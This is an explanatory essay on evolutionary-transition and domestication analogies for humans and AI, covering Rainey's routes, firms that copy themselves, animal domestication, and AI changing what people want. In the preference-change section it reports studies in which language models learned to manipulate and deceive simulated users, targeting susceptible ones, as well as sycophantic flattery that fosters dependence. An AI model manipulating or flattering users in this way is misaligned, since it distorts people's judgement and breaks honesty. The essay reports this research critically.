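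*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's press release on the article, lists three early signs: AI systems influence whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can reach; people train AI, which then shapes people; and people who rely on AI for memory and decisions may find it harder to manage without it. These are evidence that AI affects human lives, perhaps including how many children people have, but not that anything made of humans and AI reproduces.

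A single worldwide system creates a further difficulty, because natural selection needs a population whose members differ. Bownds takes the article to mean that competition between cultures could turn into faster competition between combinations of a culture and its AI. That would supply the population, but it is hard to reconcile with Rainey's 2023 argument that human societies do not leave offspring societies the way beehives leave offspring colonies. He compared one society expanding and displacing another to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom, which changes who lives where but produces no new unit of selection.

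Rainey and Hochberg acknowledge that the cell is an imperfect precedent, because two independent lineages joined to form it, while people made AI, as they did agriculture and language. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), they also think it is hard to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive, and Hochberg does not consider it necessarily threatening. heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that the two call their thesis speculative.

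### Three routes

The 2026 paper turns the point about human-made AI into a theory. Rainey uses the term "autogenic transition" for when a lineage produces a new component from within itself that then becomes part of what parents pass to offspring. Most things that lineages produce don't go this far. Duplicated genes stay inside the organism, and languages and tools change how people live without creating a new unit of selection. Transmissible cancers, such as the Tasmanian devils' facial tumour, go to the other extreme and become independent lineages. An escaped lineage can also become part of the whole, as in some laboratory populations of bacteria where mutants that at first exploited their group came to found new groups.

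For AI, Rainey distinguishes three routes.

| Route | Does the AI reproduce? | Does the human–AI whole reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting systems that shape human life | No; its developers retrain and update it | No |
| 2. AI lineages that replicate | Yes, with variation and inheritance | Yes, if they become reliably joined to humans |
| 3. AI passed from parents to children | Only by copying, as part of a child's upbringing | Yes |

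Rainey puts today's large language models, the programs behind most chatbots, on route 1. Developers keep what improves a model and build it into the next version, which resembles the inheritance of acquired traits more than Darwinian evolution. Such systems can change which people do well, and they may act as a scaffold for something else, but the combination of human and AI has no offspring. He describes one borderline case, in which institutions would allow people to reproduce only together with particular AI systems.

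Route 2 would resemble the meeting of two independent organisms. Replicating AI systems could evolve interests that diverge from human ones, and Rainey thinks stable partnerships would then need policing, punishment and partner choice like those that biologists find in other symbioses. Route 3 generalises the 2023 device rule, and he considers it the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Routes 2 and 3 can have the same outcome. Route 1 can reach it only if something else supplies the reproduction, so under Rainey's classification, using a chatbot is not yet turning anyone into the equivalent of a mitochondrion.

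### Firms that copy themselves

The paper's most plausible example concerns businesses rather than families. Businesses differ and compete, but they seldom have anything like offspring. Rainey thanks Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna for ideas on this point. Schönfeldt explains in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that training people and transferring an organisation's structure cost too much.

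AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks with some independence, could make it cheap for a firm to copy itself. The firm would first store its routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions in its AI systems. It could then copy those systems to a new site and hire people there for the remaining work, so the new firm would resemble the old one. Firms that earned more could make more copies, and those that ran short of resources could make none. Market competition would then favor some lineages of firms over others, and Rainey expects that firms would come to select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. Schönfeldt describes his results as preliminary, and they come from theoretical analysis, with no data on actual firms.

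The example avoids two weaknesses of the device rule. Software copies almost perfectly, and a firm could produce a copy of itself in months, whereas a family takes decades. Franchise chains already do something similar with manuals, layouts and training courses, so the change would be one of degree. There are still obstacles to heredity, because firms imitate their competitors, and if many of them rent the same model from the same supplier, they will differ less than families of bacteria do.

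The mitochondrion is also a poor analogy for employees because its descendants live in the descendants of its host cell. Employees have their children outside the firm, those children do not inherit the job, and the employees can resign. Their position is closer to that of the root bacteria of legumes, which each new plant takes up from the soil and rewards for cooperating. A firm that worked like this would never absorb its workers, but it could still put heavy pressure on them, and resigning might not change much in an economy full of such firms.

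### Which partner is the nucleus?

Rainey's scenarios assign the roles of nucleus and mitochondrion differently from paper to paper.

Under the 2023 device rule, the AI resembles the mitochondrion. The pair reproduces when the human has a child, and the device is then copied. Rainey recommends that only one parent pass on the device, by analogy with mitochondria. In the 2025 and 2026 papers the roles are reversed, and AI directs the whole while humans reproduce and do the physical work.

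The reversed comparison would hold fully only if AI governed human reproduction, as the nucleus governs the copying of mitochondria. Matching people on a dating service is a very weak form of this, while the borderline case on route 1 would be a strong one. Mitochondrial genes also moved into the nucleus, whereas human genes are not moving into AI systems, and a child born after every AI had shut down would have a complete human genome.

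Knowledge could move from humans to AI. If an AI system learns to run a power grid or read an X-ray, humans and the AI both have the skill for a while, and the human skill may then decay because nothing depends on it any longer. This resembles the way an organelle loses a gene once the nucleus has a working copy. But a lost skill is easier to recover than a lost gene, because the next generation is born able to learn it. Recovery needs teachers or good records, and enough time to relearn the skill before, for example, the grid fails.

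Rainey bases his warning on the broader claim that evolutionary theory does not guarantee control to the lineage that started a transition. The component best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information would take over, even if humans had made it. He is right that there is no guarantee, but the precedents do not show who would win. In all four known origins of an organelle, the host kept control and the organism that moved in lost it, and it is hard to say whether humans are the hosts. AI runs on machines that people build and power, which suggests that they are. If AI came to manage the farms, factories and power stations, however, people would be living inside a system that AI maintained.

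### Fifty models in one human generation

Inheritance from parent to child is the weakest part of the proposal. Breeders predict the effect of one generation of selection with the formula

R = h²S

where S is the difference between the chosen parents and the average of their generation, h² is the fraction of that difference that their offspring inherit, and R is the resulting change. If either S or h² is zero, selection changes nothing. When one model serves millions of people, its general behaviour is the same for all of them. It can't give one family an advantage over another, so for that part of the AI S is zero.

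The personal layer does differ. It includes stored conversations, settings and whatever else the system has recorded about its user, and parents could pass it on. But the model that reads this record keeps changing. Rambler's *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые*, a news report on a journal article, contrasts AI systems that change within months, and sometimes weeks, with a human brain that reached nearly its present size about 300,000 years ago and has changed little since.

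Assume a human generation of 25 years and a new model every six months. A family's AI then goes through 50 replacements between the birth of a parent and the birth of a child. Let f be the share of its distinctive effect on the family that survives each replacement. After n replacements the surviving share is fⁿ, which gives these results:

| New model every | Replacements in 25 years | f = 90% | f = 95% | f = 99% |
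|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 25 | 7% | 28% | 78% |
| 6 months | 50 | 0.5% | 8% | 61% |
| 3 months | 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% |

If models are replaced every six months, at least 98.6 per cent of the effect must survive each replacement for half of it to reach the next generation. Digital records can survive perfectly, but the same record may affect a child differently when a different model interprets it. A law could forbid upgrades and make each family keep its own model, but families would then be using systems 25 years out of date and would have a strong reason to break the law.

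The bacterial experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days. Thirty-five human generations would take 875 years. If a new AI model came out every six months, 1,750 would appear in that time. Any genetic adaptation of humans to an AI partner would come centuries after that partner had disappeared. By contrast, an alga's nitroplast divides in step with its host cell.

Model turnover may slow down, which would weaken the objection. Neither turnover nor the shared model is a strong objection to the firm example, in which the copied unit is an organisation. But Rainey's statement that selection would "rapidly" make humans dependent on their devices is hard to accept if it refers to genetic change. People can become dependent much faster by learning and forgetting, without natural selection.

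### Dependence without a hostile act

This last point makes the comparison useful to people who work on AI alignment. Much of their research is about detecting systems that deceive their developers or pursue goals of their own, but mitochondria lost their independence without either. Even if every AI system did what its user asked, people would save time and firms would save money by handing over tasks. After some decades, few people might be able to do the work themselves, the systems might be too useful to switch off, and nobody might be able to identify when the choice was made. Testing one model at a time would not reveal the problem, because no single model would have done anything wrong.

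How close are people to this? Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a response to Rainey and Hochberg, separates the ways in which people and AI can be joined. A human–AI combination might have some properties of an evolutionary individual without thinking as one, and people and AI might become closely joined in thought without forming a unit of selection. Shi describes five levels:

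1. People use AI for separate tasks, and could stop without changing how they think.
2. AI organizes or retrieves information for them, while they keep the goals and the judgement. Shi considers this common today.
3. Stable routines develop in which each side's next step regularly depends on the other's. This is emerging.
4. Shared records make the future behaviour of both depend on their history together, which may already be possible with AI agents.
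5. Human and AI maintain and revise one set of representations across time and across different kinds of task. Nobody has established that this exists.

Dependence can be severe at the lower levels. Shi's example is a navigation system that a person cannot do without but that is still an external aid. This usefully corrects the press release's list of early signs, because relying on AI for memory or decisions does not make anyone part of a larger mind, let alone a larger organism. To detect and limit the change, Shi proposes that researchers measure whether repeated use alters how people remember events and how confident they are, and that designers let users inspect, reject and delete what the system has recorded about them.

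The analogy is also weak because mitochondria have no preferences, while people can resent losing their independence and suffer from it. People can also foresee the loss, which no bacterium could. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to study past transitions in order to steer this one, with human agency as one of the aims. According to heise online, it is unclear whether existing tools are adequate for this.

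The comparison can also make merger look quicker and smoother than it was. Even the recent nitroplast has evolved with its host for tens of millions of years. Rao (2026) also applies the origin of the complex cell to AI in *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, and stresses that this origin had no single threshold. Failed mergers left no descendants, so biologists can study only the partnership that lasted. Even that partnership has not ended all conflict. Naked Science's *Внутри человеческих клеток обнаружили скрытую эволюцию ДНК* reports on a study of nearly 7,900 human cell samples, in which certain mitochondrial mutations in blood stem cells spread more than chance would predict while they were rare, and less once they exceeded about 20 per cent of the copies of mitochondrial DNA. These mutations may help a mitochondrion compete with its neighbours at the cell's expense, or small numbers of them may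 be useful to the cell.

Finally, an arrangement between a person and an AI system usually has at least three parties, not two as in the cell, because a company owns the model. The company can alter the system, raise its price or withdraw it, and a government can order it to do any of these. Someone who cannot manage without the system therefore depends on people as well as on a machine. In 2023 Rainey took such third parties into account, worrying that states and religious groups might tamper with inherited algorithms. They are much easier to overlook when humans are compared to mitochondria and AI to the nucleus.

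## Humans in the place of domesticated animals

Unlike mitochondria, domesticated animals such as dogs and hens have preferences and can live well or badly under another species' management. In that respect they are more like people. The comparison also does not require humans to merge with AI, since people could go on having children of their own while AI systems ran much of what their lives depended on.

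Butler compared humans under machines to domesticated animals in 1863, and later writers have mostly repeated the comparison in a sentence or two, as a warning or a joke. They seldom discuss how animals became domesticated, though that affects what the comparison implies for people.

### How domestication works

Taming changes one animal within its own life. A hand-reared wolf may accept people, but its cubs will not unless somebody hand-rears them too. Domestication changes a population over generations, until the young are easier to handle from birth. An animal that gets used to people releases stress hormones at a different rate. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) use the term domestication once that change is heritable.

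Domestication usually selects for tameness first. An animal that panics near people escapes, hurts itself or fails to breed in a pen, so calmer animals leave more young. *Companion animals support human wellbeing and health* describes selection for tameness as the general mechanism of domestication, and says this selection shifts much of an animal's social interest from its own kind to humans.

Selection for usefulness adds to this, even when the keeper has no plan. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they value most and kill the others. According to *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* (Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández, 2026), he thought unconscious selection had played a fundamental role. It also preserves traits that no one wanted,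 because they happen to occur in the favoured animals.

Control over mating speeds up these changes, but it can also cause inbreeding and a loss of genetic variation. *That's So Last Season* compares the genomes of farmed and wild Arctic foxes and finds both in the farmed lines, which fur farmers have bred intensively only since the early 1900s.

Animals grow more dependent on people who feed them, shelter them and protect them from predators, because selection for finding food and shelter and avoiding predators weakens. Camera traps that ran for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms recorded cats only at farms still in use.

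That result comes from *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025), which also describes how chickens came to live with people. Dry rice farming attracted their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, and more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. No one set out to create a meat animal. Something similar may be happening to raccoons in American cities. *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used photographs from the public to compare urban and rural raccoons, and found that the urban ones have shorter snouts, as many domesticated mammals do. Photographs can't show whether the difference is inherited, so this is only a hint of early domestication.

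### Control, benefit or dependence

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of domestication. Spengler and colleagues list about fifty published definitions and sort them by nine criteria, including whether one organism must control the other, whether either must benefit, and whether the change must be heritable. Whether humans could count as domesticated, and what would have to happen to them first, depends on the definition.

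In *What is domestication?*, Purugganan (2022) defines domestication as arising from a specialized mutualism (a relationship that benefits both partners) in which one species controls the fitness of another to gain resources or services. This definition covers farming insects as well as human farmers. It also leads him to doubt that humans are domesticated, since no other species controlled their fitness. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* points out that the answer can change if domestication doesn't require anyone to select who breeds.

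Lord and colleagues reject both human control and mutual benefit as criteria for domestication. Between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Benefit is hard to establish even for humans. Farming brought them more carbohydrate but also worse teeth and vitamin deficiencies, and measles most likely came from a cattle virus. Lord and colleagues therefore call a population domestic if it can no longer sustain itself outside a human-made environment. Their definition excludes humans.

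Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects that bed bugs would then count as domesticated and racehorses would not. He adds that a population could become domestic without evolving. For example, birds that nest in tree holes come to depend on nest boxes once people fell the old forests. Kohl prefers a version of Darwin's idea, in which a domesticated population provides people with a service or resource and evolves to provide more of it.

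Spengler and colleagues go furthest in the other direction. They count any heritable change that results from interactions with humans as domestication, so garden weeds, birds at a feeder and people themselves all qualify. Kosovsky and two colleagues replied in 2026 that this effectively removes the distinction between domesticated species and species that merely live around people, and that domestication is too important to treat mainly as a matter of definition. In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of ‘domestication’* (2026), Spengler and Oliveira largely accept the criticism about the lost distinction but insist that a science has to define its terms.

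They spend most of the reply on Lord and colleagues. Spengler used to see cats deep in the forests of upstate New York. Now that conservation measures have brought back the coyotes, a feral cat there would be a rare sight. They argue that, by Lord and colleagues' test, protecting wildlife makes cats more domesticated.

None of the four definitions has become standard, but a question about people doesn't require choosing one, because each describes a different thing that could happen. The table puts AI in the role that humans have in the original definitions.

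| Definition | What makes a population domesticated | What would have to happen to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Purugganan | Another species controls its fitness to gain resources or services | AI would largely determine who has children, and would gain something by it |
| Kohl | It serves another species and evolves to serve it better | Later generations would inherit traits that made them more useful to AI |
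| Spengler and colleagues | Its inherited traits change through the interaction | Living with AI would change human heredity in any direction |
| Lord and colleagues | It cannot sustain itself outside an environment the other has made | People could not keep up their numbers without an economy that AI runs |

Only the last row could come true within a few decades, because of the weakness that Kohl identifies. If people forgot how to run farms and water supplies without AI, they would depend on it completely while remaining genetically the same. *What do we owe feral animals?* describes a scheme that separates an animal's dependence on human systems from its adaptation to them. Farm animals score high on both. Polar bears whose sea ice is melting have come to depend on people without being adapted to live with them, and humans who suddenly came to depend on AI would be in a similar position.

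### Smaller brains and friendly foxes

The measured effect of domestication on brain size is less dramatic than the shrinkage described in many popular accounts. Some writers worry that something similar to this shrinkage will happen to people who let machines think for them.

Pigs are reputed to have lost more brain size than any other domesticated animal, up to 40 per cent in studies from the 1970s and 1980s. In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) used scans of 92 adult skulls to measure the space the brain had filled. They compared hunted French wild boar with farm pigs, Australian feral pigs, and wild-born boar raised in captivity. Mainland farm pigs had 18 per cent less brain volume than the hunted boar. No single domestic breed differed significantly from the hunted boar, though the groups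 were small.

The two remaining groups help to separate the effects of inheritance from those of experience. The captive boar had brains at least as large as those of the hunted boar (the median was 6 per cent larger, which may be chance), so growing up in a pen did not shrink their brains. The feral pigs descend from domestic animals brought to Australia in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They have not regained the brain size of wild boar, perhaps because food and water are scarce there.

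Estimates of how much cats' brains shrank under domestication depend heavily on which wild relative they are compared with. Lesch, Kitchener and colleagues (2022), in *Cranial volume and palate length of cats*, filled 102 skulls with glass beads and weighed the beads. After allowing for skull length, domestic cats had about 12 cubic centimetres less brain space than European wildcats, but only about 2.5 less than African wildcats, their ancestors.

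*Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and Karlsson, 2020) reports that, in several species, researchers compared domestic animals with animals that were not their ancestors. They compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which turned out to descend from early domestic horses, and sheep with a species whose lineage had split off more than a million years ago. The paper also reports that dogs of average size show no significant difference in brain size from modern wolves.

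There is evidence of a real, inherited difference in brain size in some breeds. *The Australian dingo* describes an experiment with 45 wolves, 22 dogs and 82 wolf–poodle hybrids. Wolf brains were 29.8 per cent heavier than poodle brains, first-generation hybrids fell in between, and about 30 per cent of the second generation had brains like those of wolves or poodles. This pattern suggests a genetic cause, though the evidence concerns poodles rather than dogs in general. *The reduction in relative brain size in the domesticated dog* finds that this reduction is not unique among the dog's wild relatives.

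A smaller brain doesn't necessarily mean that an animal has become stupid. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and selection for fast growth, milk or large litters may have diverted that energy elsewhere.

The Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began the best-known experiment on domestication in 1959. As *Being a Dog* describes, he tested hundreds of silver foxes, a dark variety of the red fox, for friendliness towards people and bred from the friendliest. Over about 60 years he and his successors produced foxes with much lower levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. According to *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs*, the tame line also showed more of what biologists call the domestication syndrome, a set of features that often go with domestication, including pale patches, floppy ears and curly tails.

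Critics have concentrated on the experiment's starting point, because Belyaev's foxes came from fur farms and not from the wild. *Fear and Foxes* reports that mitochondrial DNA traces their ancestry to Canada, where fur farmers on Prince Edward Island had kept foxes that had fine fur and could breed in captivity. If the farms had already changed the foxes, the experiment did not reproduce domestication from the beginning. Lesch and colleagues describe the reply of Belyaev's defenders, who say that he knew where the foxes came from and that his team always compared the tame line with unselected foxes from the same farms.

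The reply defends the experiment's central result, since both lines had the same background and only one was selected for friendliness. It gives less support to the larger claim that taming a wild animal produces the whole syndrome. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* finds that skulls differ more between wild and farmed foxes than between tame and unselected farmed foxes, though the samples were small.

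Researchers still dispute whether the syndrome exists. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2021), in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained*, defend the idea that domestication alters neural crest cells, embryonic cells that contribute to pigment, parts of the face and the glands that respond to stress. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* offers the rival account stated in its title. *The taming of the neural crest* notes that most domesticated mammals have only some of the syndrome's features. All of them are tame, but Lord, Larson and Karlsson remark that this is because people don't call an animal domesticated unless it is tame.

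Someone who decides which animals breed can change a population's temperament within a few generations. Foxes breed once a year, so the 60 years of the fox experiment allowed about 60 generations. At 25 years per generation, the same number would take humans about 1,500 years, and someone would have to choose the parents in every generation.

### Billions of chickens

Domesticated animals have done extremely well if success is measured by number of descendants. Lord and colleagues estimate that humans, livestock and pets together make up 94 per cent of the world's mammal biomass. The last aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, died in Poland in 1627, while domestic cattle now number about 1.5 billion.

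Chickens are the clearest test of that reasoning. According to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, more than 25 billion chickens are alive at any time, and farmers slaughter more than 70 billion a year. There is no reliable count of red junglefowl, but even if there were ten million, domestic chickens would outnumber them by 2,500 to 1.

| | Red junglefowl | Broiler (a chicken bred for meat) |
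|---|---|---|
| Age at death | Most chicks die young; survivors can live for years | Usually 5 to 7 weeks |
| Surroundings | Forest and scrub, in small groups | Usually a shed with thousands of others |
| Body | Selection favours survival | Breeders select for fast growth and breast meat |
| Offspring | Adults that survive breed | None, because slaughter comes before maturity |

European Union law allows farms that meet certain conditions to keep up to 42 kilograms of live chicken per square metre, or nearly 17 birds of 2.5 kilograms each. The birds' fast growth is also part of the problem. For *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, Zuidhof, Schneider and colleagues (2014) raised three strains on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds of the 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and birds of the 2005 strain about 4.2 kilograms.

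Broiler chickens' legs have not kept pace with their growth. *Leg disorders in broiler chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) found that, of 51,000 birds assessed on British farms at an average age of 40 days, more than a quarter walked poorly and about 3 per cent could hardly walk.

Life in the wild is also hard. If a junglefowl hen hatches 15 chicks in her lifetime and the population is stable, on average two will survive to replace their parents. The other 13 will die first, many of them within weeks, from hunger, cold or predators. Many wild chicks therefore have short lives too, but breeders have given the broiler a body that is liable to hurt and a place where it can do little of what a chicken is inclined to do.

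If N animals live lives worth q on average to the animals themselves, their total welfare is N × q. Increasing N raises the total when q is positive and lowers it when q is negative, and the size of the population does not show which is the case.

Few chickens share even in the species' reproductive success. A broiler leaves no offspring, and its genes reach the next flock through small pedigree lines that a handful of breeding companies keep. Hatcheries in most countries kill the male chicks of egg-laying breeds at about a day old, because they don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat. A back-garden hen has the same ancestors as a broiler and may live for eight years. Their lives differ mainly because their owners want different things from them.

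### From Butler's horse to Hinton's chicken

As a young man in New Zealand, Butler published his letter *Darwin among the Machines* in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes its best-known prediction, that humans will one day be to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thought people would probably be better off, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. Machines would therefore treat humans kindly, as people on the whole treated their horses, dogs and cattle. He even wrote that meat-eating had added more to the happiness of animals than it had taken away.

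Chicken farming is a good test of that argument because farmers depend on chickens. But they depend on the flock and can replace any single bird. This kind of dependence guarantees that the species will continue and that the animals will get enough care to stay productive, but it guarantees little about how well they live.

Butler had doubts. The same letter imagined a time when machines could reproduce without help, and ended with a call to destroy them. In a second letter, in 1865, he treated machines as extensions of the human body that might improve the species. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) returned to the darker view. Its machines evolve somewhat as parasites do, by preying on people's "grovelling preference" for their material over their spiritual interests. He feared that because machines equalise people's powers, selection for bodily strength might weaken until the human body became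 rudimentary.

Taylor and Dorin also discuss fiction on this theme. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), physically feeble people live underground, and a global machine supplies everything they need until it breaks down. In John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), a machine has looked after its makers so well that they can no longer look after themselves. It decides that its presence harms them and leaves.

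Researchers and engineers took up the comparison later. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that if people were lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. Minsky later disputed quotations in that article. In early 2015 Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, wondered whether humans would be gods, family pets or ants. Within months he had come to see life as a pet as pleasant, and he told an audience in Texas that he had started feeding his dog fillet steak because he would want to be treated the same way.

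In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a dozen possible outcomes, including a zookeeper scenario in which an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. He lists this separately from the benevolent dictator scenario, in which most people regard their situation as good. The scientist James Lovelock was more hopeful in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings to think far faster than people and to regard them much as people regard plants. But he thought these beings would also need a cool planet, and would therefore want to keep organic life going.

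Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 that anyone wondering what life is like when one is no longer the most intelligent species should ask a chicken. Two months later he proposed a different model for the relationship between AI and humans, in which AI is like a mother who responds to a baby much less capable than she is.

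Together, these versions cover most of what humans do with animals. They differ on whether the machine would want company, a specimen, a stable climate or a product. Wozniak's dog and Hinton's chicken are both domesticated, so comparing humans to domesticated animals doesn't by itself show which man is right.

### Changing what people want

Farmers can make a herd content by giving the animals what they want, or by breeding animals that want less or object less to what they get. Breeding often costs less. AI raises the same problem for humans, since it could change what people want or object to without breeding them.

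A person's satisfaction with an outcome x depends on their preferences p, so it can be written u(x, p). A helpful system takes p as given and looks for the x that makes u large. A system that can influence p could instead change p until an x that is easy to provide scores well. Developers who measure only u can't tell which of these the system has done. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this concern about recommendation algorithms, arguing that a system that maximises clicks can succeed by making its users' tastes more predictable.

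Language models can learn a version of this. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. The models learned manipulative tactics and learned to target susceptible users, even when these were only 2 per cent of all users. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what the training rewards but not how often it would lead to real people being manipulated. The incentive also exists outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users excessively, and said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

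There is evidence that AI systems can change people's views. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Their texts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

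The influence can be for the better. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had a model argue with 2,190 Americans, each about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British participants and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate.

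Flattery may matter more than argument, because people like it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In their experiments, participants who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers as better and were more inclined to use the system again. This resembles the breeder's feedback loop, except that selection favours systems that keep their users coming back, while the users change through experience.

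Habits and skills can also change. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations without AI before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other factors may have contributed to the fall.

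For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. People spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Most of the other experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and none followed people for years. The experiments show that AI systems can shift opinions and habits, but not whether they would change a whole population's basic values, or by how much.

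All of these changes happen within an individual's lifetime. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, does not count such changes as domestication because all captive animals undergo them. By that standard, AI at most tames its users. The distinction matters because domestication is harder to reverse. Australia's feral pigs still have small brains after some two centuries of freedom, whereas a child whose parents could not do without a chatbot starts with the same capacities as anyone else. But a breeder has to wait for the next generation, while an AI system can influence everyone alive at once and then their children from early childhood. If nobody interrupts it, taming that starts afresh in each generation could last as long as domestication.

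### Comfort in place of self-government

People could be healthy, safe and content under a kind AI and still lack independence. Alexis de Tocqueville raised this concern about human government in *Democracy in America* in 1840. He feared a mild government that would provide for all its citizens' needs, spare them the trouble of thinking, and turn them into a flock of timid, hard-working animals with itself as the shepherd.

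A well-kept dog has no say in whether its owner moves house, has it neutered or gives it away, and its good life depends on the owner's continued goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues similarly that a servant with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind and the servant could do nothing about it. Someone who cares only about how pleasant life feels may reply that the risk is small and the comfort real. That reply is reasonable if the kindness is certain to last, but people who had given up the means to object could no longer ensure that it would.

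Approval ratings and scores on satisfaction surveys would be high in Wozniak's version of the future, and they might be higher still if the system had first lowered people's expectations. To detect the loss, alignment researchers would need to ask other questions, such as whether people can refuse a decision or switch to another arrangement, and whether anything changes when they complain. Tegmark distinguishes the zookeeper from the benevolent dictator by how the humans feel, but the answers to these questions would be nearly the same for both.

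### What the breeder wanted

The main thing the livestock comparison hides is that breeders wanted meat, eggs, wool, labour, protection or company from their animals. This explains both the care and the harm. Farmers fed and sheltered chickens because chickens were useful, and bred them into painful shapes for the same reason. It is not clear what an AI system would want from human bodies, and nobody has proposed a plausible product comparable to eggs. An AI system with no use for people would have no reason to keep them as livestock. In that case, the closer precedent may be the fall in the number of working horses once engines replaced them.

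At present, the company behind an AI system is usually the one that wants people's attention, subscriptions and data. Kohl's definition partly fits this relationship, since users provide these resources and companies adjust their products to obtain more of them. It doesn't fit with respect to heredity, because no company chooses which of its users have children. Until something does, people may become better customers without the inherited changes that would make them a distinct breed.

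The image of the breeder can also mislead by suggesting that nothing will happen unless somebody intends it. Junglefowl came to the rice fields for the grain, and the people there did not eat them for centuries. By the time anyone wanted a faster-growing bird, chickens already lived in the farmyard and depended on it. Deliberate breeding came late and did the worst damage, because the birds could no longer leave. If people follow a similar path, their early dependence on AI might be convenient and mostly harmless, and the danger would come from whoever or whatever later found a use for them.

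Humans also make AI systems, whereas animals did not make humans. Developers train these systems, choose among versions and discard the ones that misbehave, which has led some writers to regard AI as the domesticated party. Humans can read about what happened to other species that began living with a more powerful one and discuss it with each other, which junglefowl could not do.

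## Whether AI is the domesticated party instead

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made the fullest case that AI is the domesticated party and humans are the breeders. They were answering Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. A group that included Szathmáry, who helped found the theory of evolutionary transitions, replied to their paper in 2026.

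### Control over copying

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, judge domestication by who controls reproduction, much as Purugganan does. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral. House cats are at best half domesticated by this test, because most mate as they please. For an AI model, reproduction means that somebody develops, copies and releases it. GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild. People also decide which models to withdraw.

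AI models also count as domesticated under most other definitions. They provide a service and change to provide more of it, which is Kohl's test. They cannot last without the computers and electricity that people supply, which is close to Lord and colleagues' test. The choice of definition therefore matters much less for AI than it did for humans.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI models meet the three conditions for natural selection, since they vary, resemble their predecessors and differ in how widely people copy them. But wolves and poodles both meet those conditions, which don't specify who or what does the selecting. A wolf leaves more descendants if it gets food and holds off rivals. A pet dog leaves more if its owner likes it, and one that attacks people may be killed before it can breed. Developers likewise retrain or drop models that lie to users or threaten them, so Boudry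 and Friederich see no reason to expect AI to have a wild animal's drives by default.

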